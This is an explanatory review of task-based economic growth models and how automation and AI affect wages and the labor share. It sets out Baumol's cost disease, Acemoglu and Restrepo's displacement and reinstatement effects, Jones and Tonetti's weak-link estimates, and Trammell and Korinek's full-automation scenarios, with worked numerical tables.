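# Bottlenecks, task-based growth models and the value of human labor under AI

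## How task models work, and Acemoglu and Restrepo on new tasks

Task-based growth models describe an economy's output as the result of many separate tasks, such as driving a truck, reading an X-ray or settling a customer's complaint. People perform some of these tasks, and capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, performs the rest. Automation happens when capital becomes able to do a task that only people could do before. Economists use the models to study whether human work keeps its value as machines do more. Artificial intelligence has made that question more pressing because it may in time be able to do every task.

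The "value" of human labor can mean the wage, which is what a unit of labor earns in real terms, or the labor share, which is the fraction of all income that goes to workers. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten workers produce 100 units a year and receive 60 of them as wages, so each earns 6 and the labor share is 60 percent. If automation raises output to 200 and total wages to 80, each worker earns 8, but the labor share falls to 40 percent. If output had risen only to 120, a 40 percent share would have given each worker 4.8. The wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so a falling share lowers the wage only if output per worker grows too little to make up for it.

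### Substitution and Baumol's cost disease

The effects of automation depend on how readily one input replaces another when prices change. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about ε percent more of it relative to the other. When ε is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and buyers switch so much that the cheaper input's share of spending rises. When ε is below 1, they are gross complements, and buyers switch so little that the cheaper input's share falls. When ε is exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, spending shares don't change.

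Many papers write the same information as ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, which is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 2 gives ρ = 0.5. The advantage of ρ is that it fits straight into the usual formula for combining tasks into output,

Y = (∫ Yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and the integral adds up over all tasks. As ρ becomes very negative, output comes to depend on whichever task the economy does least of.

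Task models involve two kinds of substitution. Within a task that machines can do, capital may replace labor one for one. Substitution between tasks may be very limited, since more trucking doesn't get an X-ray read. The economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labor reflects both. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take this elasticity to be no higher than 1 today.

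In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity grows unevenly across sectors whose outputs are complements. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth take up more of it. Suppose an hour of work yields either one haircut or one shirt, and households want equal numbers of both whatever the prices. Eleven hours of work then produce five and a half of each, and half of all spending goes on haircuts. If shirtmaking becomes ten times as productive, eleven hours produce ten of each, with ten of those hours spent cutting hair. A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts, so haircuts take up 91 percent of spending. Household consumption has not even doubled, and if shirts took no labor, eleven hours would still produce only eleven of each.

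This is Baumol's cost disease, and the haircut is a bottleneck task because it limits output however many shirts the economy can make. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The barber works exactly as before but can buy ten times as many shirts with an hour's pay.

### Zeira's model and its failed prediction

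Much of the modern literature builds on Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studies inventions that save labor but need more capital. Producers gain from these inventions only where wages are high enough, so only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the gap between those countries and the rest.

Aghion and colleagues reduce the model to a simple form. Output is the product of all the task quantities, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, and the powers add up to one. (This is the Cobb–Douglas case, with ε = 1.) A unit of labor makes one unit of any task, until somebody automates the task, after which a unit of capital can make it instead. If firms assign capital and labor to the tasks in the best way, total output becomes, up to a constant,

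Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α is the combined weight of the tasks that capital does. It is therefore the automated share, which later models treat separately and for which the usual symbol here will be β. It also equals the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, so workers receive 1 − α.

Automation raises growth in this model as well. Suppose the supply of labor stays the same and people invest a constant fraction of output, so that in the long run capital grows as fast as output. If technology improves at rate g, output grows at g plus α times its own growth rate, because some of the extra output becomes capital, which produces more output. Output therefore grows at g/(1 − α). If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the work, 2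 percent when they do half and 3 percent when they do two thirds.

Automation has proceeded for at least two hundred years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. Yet growth and the capital share, which should both have climbed steadily as a result, were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, at least in the United States. Economists call this stability the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who drew attention to it in the late 1950s. A usable model has to explain how so much automation left both roughly unchanged.

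There are two well-known fixes. Aghion and colleagues make the tasks complements, so the tasks people still do become bottlenecks and support the labor share. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo instead let the list of tasks change. New tasks for people may have appeared about as fast as machines have taken over old ones.

### A range of tasks that moves

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) arranges tasks along a line, from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. At any moment the economy uses the tasks between N − 1 and N. When somebody invents a new task, N moves up and the oldest task drops out, so the range keeps a length of one. Acemoglu and Restrepo have in mind cases like railroads, which put stagecoach drivers out of work but also created jobs for conductors, machinists and repairmen.

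A second point on the line, I, marks how far automation technology has come. Machines can do any task at or below I, and only people can do the tasks above it. If N is 10 and I is 9.4, the economy uses the tasks from 9 to 10 and machines can do the lowest 40 percent of them, so β = 0.4.

Firms use a machine for a task it can do only if it is cheaper than a worker. Write W for the wage and R for the rental price of capital, which is the cost of using one unit of capital for a given time. In the simplest version, a unit of capital makes one unit of any task it can do, while a worker makes γ(i) units of task i. A unit of task i therefore costs R with a machine and W/γ(i) with a worker. If R is 10 and W is 30, machines are cheaper in every task where a worker makes fewer than three units. The model's central assumption is that γ(i) rises along the line, so people have their greatest advantage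 over machines in the newest tasks. Machines therefore do all tasks up to I or up to the point where the two costs are equal, whichever comes first. If the costs become equal before I, firms use workers for the tasks between that point and I, even though machines could do them.

Suppose that I is the lower of the two limits, so that firms would automate more if they could. An advance in automation then takes tasks away from workers and squeezes the same number of people into a narrower range of work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper and the economy richer, which raises demand for every task, including those that people still do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks have a reinstatement effect, which widens the range of work for people again. If N rises from 10 to 10.1 in the example while I stays at 9.4, the bottom tenth of the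 old range, which machines did, disappears, and β falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

### When automation lowers wages, and how it can correct itself

The displacement effect always reduces the labor share in this model. Whether the wage also falls depends on how much the new machines save. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the labor share is 1 − β. If β rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the labor share drops from 60 to 55 percent, and output per worker must rise by 9 percent to keep the wage level. If machines do the newly automated tasks for 20 percent less than workers did, output rises by only about 1 percent, because the saving applies to just a twentieth of all tasks, and the wage falls by roughly 7 percent. With a fixed stock of capital, the machines would have to do these tasks for under a fifth of what workers cost before the wage could rise.

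So the danger to wages comes from mediocre machines that are only just cheap enough for a firm to install. They displace as many workers as better machines would but barely reduce costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo later called these "so-so" technologies and gave automated customer service as an example.

Over time, however, the capital stock grows. Automation raises the return on capital, so people save and build more of it until the return falls back to its ordinary level. At that point the gain from cheaper production goes entirely to labor, the input whose supply cannot grow, and the wage ends up higher than it started. But the labor share stays lower, and a worker who lives through the adjustment might still reasonably dislike it.

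The full version of the model also explains where automation and new tasks come from. Researchers work on whichever pays better. When automation gets ahead, it raises productivity more than wages, so labor becomes cheap relative to what it produces. This makes further automation less profitable and inventing tasks that use people more profitable, so research shifts toward new tasks until they catch up. In the balanced state, I and N advance at the same speed, β and the labor share stay constant, and wages rise along with output. Unlike Zeira's model, this one can therefore match the Kaldor facts.

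Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a powerful force but say there is "no guarantee" that it is strong enough. A balance between profits doesn't ensure a good outcome either. If wages are higher than what workers could get elsewhere, automation saves a firm more than it saves society, so the market automates too much.

Their model can also end with all tasks automated, if the rental price of capital is low enough relative to the wage in the long run. Inventing a new task for people is profitable only if people do it more cheaply than machines. When capital is cheap enough, machines cost less even at the top of the line, where workers are most productive, so nobody has a reason to invent work for people and the correction stops.

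### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, looked for these effects in US industry data. They measured labor demand by the total wage bill per capita and separated its growth into the parts due to productivity growth, shifts in activity between industries with high and low labor shares, and firms' ordinary response to changing prices of labor and capital. They attributed the remainder to a change in which tasks people do.

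They calculated that remainder for each industry. Using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, they calculated how much wages and capital prices should have changed the industry's labor share, and subtracted this from the actual change. They counted a negative unexplained change over five years as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

| Contribution to growth of the US wage bill, percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
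|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total growth per head, including smaller effects | 2.5 | 1.33 |

For the first forty years, displacement and reinstatement canceled almost exactly, much as they do on the model's balanced path. After 1987 displacement rose, and reinstatement offset only half of it. The net loss of 0.35 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent of labor demand over the three decades. Displacement was higher in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year. Productivity growth, which is supposed to offset displacement, also slowed after 1987. This accounts for more of the slowdown in wage bill growth than the change in tasks does, 0.86 percentage points a year against 0.34.

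These figures are somewhat uncertain because the task effects are residuals, which can include anything else that moves an industry's labor share, such as growing market power among its firms. If an industry automated old tasks and created new ones in the same five years, the figures show only the difference, so both effects may be larger than they look. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the residuals with more direct signs of automation and new tasks. Industries with more robots and more routine jobs tended to show shifts against labor, and industries with more new job titles tended to show shifts in its favor. This makes the interpretation plausible but doesn't establish the size of the effects.

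Acemoglu and Restrepo examined which workers lost from automation in a later study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over, based on how far the group specialized in routine jobs in industries that automated quickly. Between 1980 and 2016, pay fell the most, relative to other groups, for those that lost the most tasks. These task losses account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over that period. The relationship held when they allowed for market power and the decline of unions.

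"Wage structure" means the pay of groups compared with one another, so an estimate of this kind can be right even if automation raised the average wage. It does support the model's warning about mediocre machines, since Acemoglu and Restrepo find that these large changes in inequality can accompany modest productivity gains. In a more recent review, *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) still give automation and new tasks a central role in recent labor market trends. They also point out that simple comparisons between groups miss economy-wide effects, which researchers need a full model to estimate.

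### Could machines do the new tasks too?

All this evidence comes from decades in which machines lacked many human abilities, so new work went to people partly because nothing else could do it. Trammell and Korinek accept the historical pattern, citing research by David Autor and colleagues on the growth of new occupations such as web developer and data scientist. They somewhat doubt how new this work is, since most white-collar professions might count as specialized descendants of the scribe or the philosopher. But they also conclude from the pattern that forecasters who extrapolate from the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, may badly underestimate how far off full automation is, because the list of tasks keeps growing and the additions are often harder.

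Their objection is that people have a finite set of mental and physical capabilities, and every task a person can do draws on that set, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. Once machines can replicate all of these capabilities, they can do each new task as soon as it appears. On Acemoglu and Restrepo's line, the automation threshold I would then move up together with N, and no tasks would remain that only people can do.

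In the 2018 model, machines that can do a task take it over only if they are cheaper than workers, which could keep people employed for some time if capable machines were scarce. But Trammell and Korinek argue elsewhere in their review that as long as somebody can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build them. They write that the economy then enters a period of rapid growth and a declining labor share "regardless of whether new tasks continue to emerge". Wages could rise or fall during that period.

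The disagreement is about γ, the assumption that people's advantage over machines keeps growing as tasks become newer. If it does, people can stay cheaper than machines in the newest tasks even while wages rise forever. The assumption was reasonable for past machines, since a loom doesn't become more productive when somebody invents a new kind of office work. But whatever makes a person more productive in a new task should also make a machine with every human capability more productive. The objection therefore seems right about such a machine, but it does not show that machines are close to having all those capabilities, and it does not address services for which customers insist on having a person.

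Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for the limiting case, since their model includes a condition under which all tasks are automated. New tasks protect labor in the model only while capital is expensive enough relative to the wage. Restrepo has since gone further by modeling an economy run on compute, the computing capacity that AI systems need, in which machines can do all the work that growth depends on.

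## Aghion, Jones and Jones: wages while some tasks still need people

In the model by Aghion and colleagues, tasks are gross complements, so the substitution parameter ρ is negative. Machines can then take over most of the work without capital receiving most of the income, even if nobody invents new tasks for people.

### Deriving the two shares

As in Zeira's model, capital does the automated tasks and labor does the rest, with one unit of input for each unit of a task. Every task is equally important, so the economy spreads each input evenly. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labor. Putting these amounts into the formula that combines tasks into output gives

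Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

which simplifies to

Y = A[β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

In competitive markets, each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. The ratio of the capital share to the labor share is then

(β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) (K/L)^ρ.

Automation raises β, which shifts income toward capital. But as people accumulate capital, K/L rises, which shifts income back toward labor because ρ is negative. The extra capital makes automated goods cheaper, and total spending on them falls, as it did for shirts in the example of Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between automation and cheaper automated goods. They say economists don't yet know enough about how automation advances to predict which effect will be stronger.

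### Why workers need the capital stock to grow

If ρ = −1, so that ε = 0.5, and A and L both equal 1, output is Y = 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²). The table combines two levels of automation with two capital stocks.

| Automated share (β) | Capital (K) | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3.9 | 97% | 3.76 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 16.7 | 67% | 11.1 |

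With β at 0.5 and K at 4, each automated task gets 8 units of capital, while each remaining task gets 2 units of labor. The human tasks are the bottleneck, so if K grows to 32 and β stays the same, output rises by only 21 percent, and no amount of capital could push it above 4. Workers receive nearly all income because their labor is almost the only scarce input left.

Automation without new capital has the opposite effect. When β rises to 0.8 and K stays at 4, output grows from 3.2 to 5 but the wage falls from 2.56 to 1. Every task now gets 5 units of capital or labor, and a machine costs as much as a worker, so firms would gain nothing by automating further.

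The return on a unit of capital has meanwhile jumped from 0.16 to 1, which gives people a strong reason to build more capital. By the time K reaches 32, the return has fallen to 0.17 and the wage is 11.1, more than four times its starting level. The labor share has still fallen, from 80 to 67 percent, because the rise in β multiplies the ratio of capital income to labor income by 16 and the extra capital divides it by only 8. An eightfold increase in the capital stock could take decades, and workers would be poorer for part of that time if the automation came first.

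In this model, automation works like a rise in labor's productivity. The same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labor, 5 units instead of 2 in the example. This has the same effect on output as multiplying the workforce by 6.25. The capital stock has to cover more tasks, so each unit of capital counts for less. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more productive instead of labor, as it does when ε is above 1.

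### Nearly everything automated, two-thirds for labor

Aghion and colleagues then simulate an economy that starts with no automation and automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks, β, rises toward 100 percent but never reaches it. The capital share of income starts at zero and levels off at about one-third, so workers still receive about two-thirds of income even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Because the labor share stabilizes, wages eventually grow as fast as output per worker.

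This result holds only if automation is slow enough for capital accumulation to keep pace. Pascual Restrepo worked out for Aghion and colleagues that if the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year is too high relative to the investment rate, the capital share tends to 100 percent. Suppose again that ρ = −1, that people invest 20 percent of output and that 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year then leads to a capital share of 35 percent, but at 7.5 percent or more, the capital share tends to 100 percent. Workers need not become poorer even then. If 10 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year, wages would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, but output would grow by 15 percent, so the labor share would still tend to zero.

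The simulation also leaves out every kind of technical change other than automation. Machines get better at tasks they already do, as when farmers replaced the plow with the tractor and later with the GPS-guided harvester. When Aghion and colleagues allow for this, growth, the capital share or both tend to rise over time. Steady growth with stable shares is still possible if machines improve at exactly the right speed to offset automation, but there is no obvious reason why they should. The simulation therefore shows that near-complete automation can leave labor with most of the income, but not that this is likely.

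### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied a version of this model to US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. (Charles Jones also co-wrote the earlier model.) They let people and machines improve at different speeds in every task. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

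Growth in total factor productivity, meaning the growth in output that more capital and labor cannot explain, is then

baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

In US private business between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 gives about 1.3, so the faster improvement of machines accounts for essentially all productivity growth, leaving baseline growth of at most −0.1 percent a year.

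To calculate this, they needed the automated share of tasks, β, for each decade, which official statistics don't include. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, β in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, at a fairly steady rate, much as in the earlier simulation.

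Jones and Tonetti set ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are below 1, and they cite a survey that puts it at 0.3 and more recent work that finds 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, which also reflect firms changing which tasks they automate when prices change. Computers' share of total income also suggests a low elasticity. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing were a gross substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

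Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the later productivity growth would not have happened. The capital share would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023, because the automated tasks would have become so cheap. They assume that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over, which they acknowledge is doubtful because researchers would have had less reason to improve them.

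### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive in some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a fraction s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If machines became infinitely productive at writing software, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with ε = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent with ε = 0.3. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti put the gain at 18 percent with ε = 0.3, though the formula gives slightly more. The gain is limited because, even with unlimited cognitive work, people would still have to do the remaining tasks.

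In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones still expects AI to transform the economy, and thinks growth could well accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links like this one. He adds that harm could arrive sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

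The argument also applies to individual jobs. Jones points out in a 2026 talk that there are more radiologists, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when AI makes some of their tasks cheaper, the others can become more valuable. Automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can therefore raise its pay, but automating all of them lowers it, as Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers. Radiologists' pay may have risen for other reasons, so the example illustrates the model but isn't a strong test of it.

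### Three possible endings

In Jones and Tonetti's long-run model, automation speeds itself up. Machines help produce ideas, and those ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. The outcome for labor depends on the last few tasks.

If machines eventually take over every task, the capital share goes to 100 percent and growth explodes.

If machines never learn to do some tasks, the capital share instead falls to zero. If people keep tasks worth 5 percent of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level when ε = 0.3. Workers then receive all the income because the other tasks cost practically nothing. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year.

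In an intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The capital share then stays near 36 percent, close to the level in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. Workers might well prefer this to receiving all the income in an economy that has nearly stopped growing, because their wages keep rising with output.

If automation continues at its historical pace, these paths look almost the same for about 75 years. Growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent by 2040, and by 2060 incomes would be infinite unless some tasks always needed people. In his later talk, Jones gives 13 percent growth by 2040 for a similar scenario he calls "Moore's Law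 everywhere".

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to historical data. That data can't be used to determine whether the last tasks will ever become automatable, so they set this by assumption. A stable labor share today is therefore weak evidence that labor will keep its share later.

### How firm the estimates are

The results depend heavily on the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT. They describe the measurement as "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. They also test other values of ε and a slower automation rate. The table gives their results for private business.

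| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| ε = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| ε = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not reported |

(A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen.) Automation remains important at each value of ε, but halving the automation rate almost removes the machines' lead. Baseline growth could then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 percent. The remaining 0.1 is only a minimum, so machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it. So the 87 percent is only as reliable as a language model's estimates of how much work machines did in 1950 and later.

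The task lists also contain only work that existed in 1950 and still exists. Jones and Tonetti treat a new technology as a new way of doing an old task, so tilling the soil counts as the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a tractor. This keeps the model manageable but leaves out the new tasks that are central to Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation of the same history.

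Estimates of future gains are even more sensitive to ε. If cognitive work is worth a third of GDP, the gain from infinitely productive machines rises from under a fifth at ε = 0.3 to 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones gives an illustrative gain of 19 percent from replacing cognitive labor worth half of all inputs in the published version of his essay. The same formula gives 19 percent at ε = 0.2, but 35 percent at 0.3 and 100 percent at 0.5.

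### Faster automation and other bottlenecks

Some critics accept the model but expect people to stop being the bottleneck much sooner. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, mostly cover machines built for particular tasks, whereas recent AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to others. Bayesian Investor therefore expects robots to do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030.

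Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to stay with people for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. As of late 2026, humanoid robots can do simple factory work such as picking and packing parts, at least in trials. This work is much more predictable than either of Jones and Tonetti's examples. But a historical average from 1950 to 2023 is also a poor guide to how quickly general-purpose robots will improve.

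*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

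Bayesian Investor also argues that ε stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labor. That goes too far for output, which would still depend on whatever was scarce, and the post itself expects energy to limit growth. Aghion and colleagues similarly note that thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants, however intelligent their designers are. But the objection is important for labor. A bottleneck raises the income of whoever supplies it, so if energy becomes the scarce input, the gains go to the owners of energy and workers lose the protection that the bottleneck gave them.

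## Trammell and Korinek: wages once machines can do every task

When capital can do every task, no human bottleneck remains to support wages. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' work on this case in 2023, revised the review in 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In nearly all the models they cover, output grows much faster and the labor share falls toward zero. Wages rise in some of the models and fall in others.

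The fall in the labor share is easiest to see when machines and people are perfect substitutes. Output is then

Y = AK + BL,

where A is the productivity of machines and B is the productivity of workers. (In the earlier formulas, A stood for technology in general.) Machines can now build more machines without human help, so capital grows exponentially even if technology never improves. The supply of labor stays the same, and the labor share, BL/(AK + BL), shrinks toward zero. If machines also get better, growth keeps accelerating.

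Trammell and Korinek describe one exception, in which machines can build other machines on their own but consumer goods still need workers. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods is exactly 1, the labor share stays constant while consumption grows rapidly. They set this case aside because it depends heavily on that exact value.

### From 80 percent automation to 100 percent

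The table continues the previous section's worked example, with ρ = −1, A = L = 1 and the capital stock still at 32.

| Automated share (β) | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.7 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 0.83 | 19.8 | 57% | 11.4 |
| 0.9 | 28.3 | 28% | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 32.6 | 8% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 33 | 3% | 1 |

Automating the last fifth of tasks doubles output and cuts the wage by 91 percent. When β is 1, a machine can replace a worker in any task, so output is K + L = 33, and one more worker adds 1 unit, the same as one more machine. Extra capital no longer raises the wage. If K grew tenfold to 320, output would be 321 and the wage would still be 1.

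The wage falls to 1, its full-automation level, slightly before automation is complete. At β = 0.97, so few tasks still need people that each of those tasks gets as much labor as each automated task gets capital. Any further automation pushes some people into tasks that machines can also do, where a worker is worth no more than a machine. With less capital, the wage reaches 1 at a lower β, which is why it was already 1 at β = 0.8 when K was only 4. In general, the wage reaches this level once β reaches K/(K + L).

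For a given capital stock, automation first raises the wage and later lowers it. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share at which the wage peaks depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In the example with K = 32, this share is about 59 percent. The paper estimates that actual labor shares are still above this level, so more automation should raise average wages for now, though wages in some sectors could fall.

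### What decides whether wages rise

The wage in the example ends at 1 because a worker produces exactly as much as a machine and neither improves. Trammell and Korinek work out what happens under other assumptions.

When machines and people are perfect substitutes, the wage equals B, so it grows only as fast as labor's own productivity. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital for the larger population. If their skills differ, both groups gain by specializing. Existing workers' total pay rises, although those with skills closest to the immigrants' may earn less.

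Robots with a different mix of skills are gross but imperfect substitutes for people, with ρ between 0 and 1. Machines can run the economy alone, but people add something slightly different, which becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful. Wages then rise with output, even if workers never become more productive. With ρ = 0.5, for example, output can take the form

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))².

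If B and L are both 1, the wage is 1 + √(AK). When AK grows from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from 11 to 101, while the labor share falls from 9 percent to 1 percent.

These results treat all capital as alike, but some capital works without people and some, such as hand tools and delivery vans, makes people more productive. Trammell and Korinek model an economy with two sectors, one that uses only robots and one in which people work with equipment. In the sector with people, output is a Cobb–Douglas function of capital and labor, and capital receives a share α of the income. Owners move their capital to wherever it earns the most, so when robots improve, they take equipment away from workers until the remaining equipment earns as much as a robot does.

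With α = 1/3, a doubling of robot productivity reduces the equipment per worker by 65 percent and the wage by 29 percent. For wages to rise, workers' own productivity has to grow fast enough to make up for the lost equipment:

g_B > α/(1 − α) × g_A,

where g_B is the growth rate of workers' productivity and g_A that of robots. When α is 1/3, the fraction α/(1 − α) is one half. Technology has raised labor's productivity by about 2 percent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. If that continued, wages would fall whenever robots improved by more than 4 percent a year, which is not a high bar for a new technology.

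Natural resources can also hold wages down, because their supply is fixed. Trammell and Korinek call them all "land" and assume that land's share of income stays constant. If technical progress improves only capital, the wage is proportional to

Y^(1 − ρ/n),

where n is the share of income that does not go to land. Wages therefore rise with output only if n is greater than ρ. Under perfect substitution ρ is 1, so wages fall, because each person has less land to work with as robots multiply. If technical progress improves labor and capital equally, wages under perfect substitution stay flat in the long run.

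The size of the fall depends on how much income goes to land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent. If n is 0.95, a tenfold rise in output lowers wages by only 11 percent under perfect substitution, but triples them if ρ = 0.5. Wages rise when ρ is below 0.95, which means an elasticity of substitution below 20. So with land's share of income this small, wages would rise even if people differed only slightly from machines, as long as better robots did not also draw equipment away from people.

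Land might not stay this cheap. If it is a gross complement to machines and labor, its share of income will rise toward 100 percent as machines multiply, and it will eventually limit output. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the earth's surface as people use. But rapid growth could use up that margin fairly quickly. At 15 percent annual growth, energy use would increase 5,000-fold in about 60 years.

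### How rising wages lead to full automation

Trammell and Korinek claim that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable, and their claim does not require robots to get cheaper. Suppose somebody has invented a robot that can do everything a worker can but costs far more than it would earn. As an ordinary economy grows, each worker uses more equipment and the wage rises, while the return on equipment stays about the same. Because the robot does a worker's job, its potential earnings rise with the wage. At some point it earns more than other equipment that costs the same.

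In their model, firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the cost of a robot. With α = 1/3, that threshold is half the cost of a robot. If a robot now costs ten times what would make it worth building, and capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, firms will start building robots in a little under 120 years, even if nobody improves them. Progress in AI and robotics brings the date forward.

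Once firms build robots, people and robots are perfect substitutes, and extra capital stops raising wages. The wage still depends on what a robot costs, because cheaper robots make building another robot more attractive than equipping a worker. With α = 1/3, halving the cost of a robot lowers the wage by about 21 percent. General technical progress raises wages by making both people and robots more productive. Wages rise overall as long as general progress is faster than α times the rate at which robots improve. With the same α, if robots improve by 6 percent a year, general progress must exceed 2 percent a year for wages to rise.

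Trammell and Korinek doubt that governments could permanently prevent the fall in the labor share by steering research toward technology that helps workers, because doing so would sacrifice more and more output. The argument for eventual full automation assumes that the cost of a robot rises more slowly than wages. That assumption might fail if robots needed some material that became very scarce.

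### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Wages on the way to full automation depend on timing. Korinek and Suh (2024) studied this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, using a model much like the worked example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity is the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. Computing power grows exponentially, so machines can do increasingly complex tasks.

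In the long run, wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. The human brain's finite computing power suggests that they do. If so, machines eventually reach that maximum, and wages collapse to the return on capital however much people save. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation.

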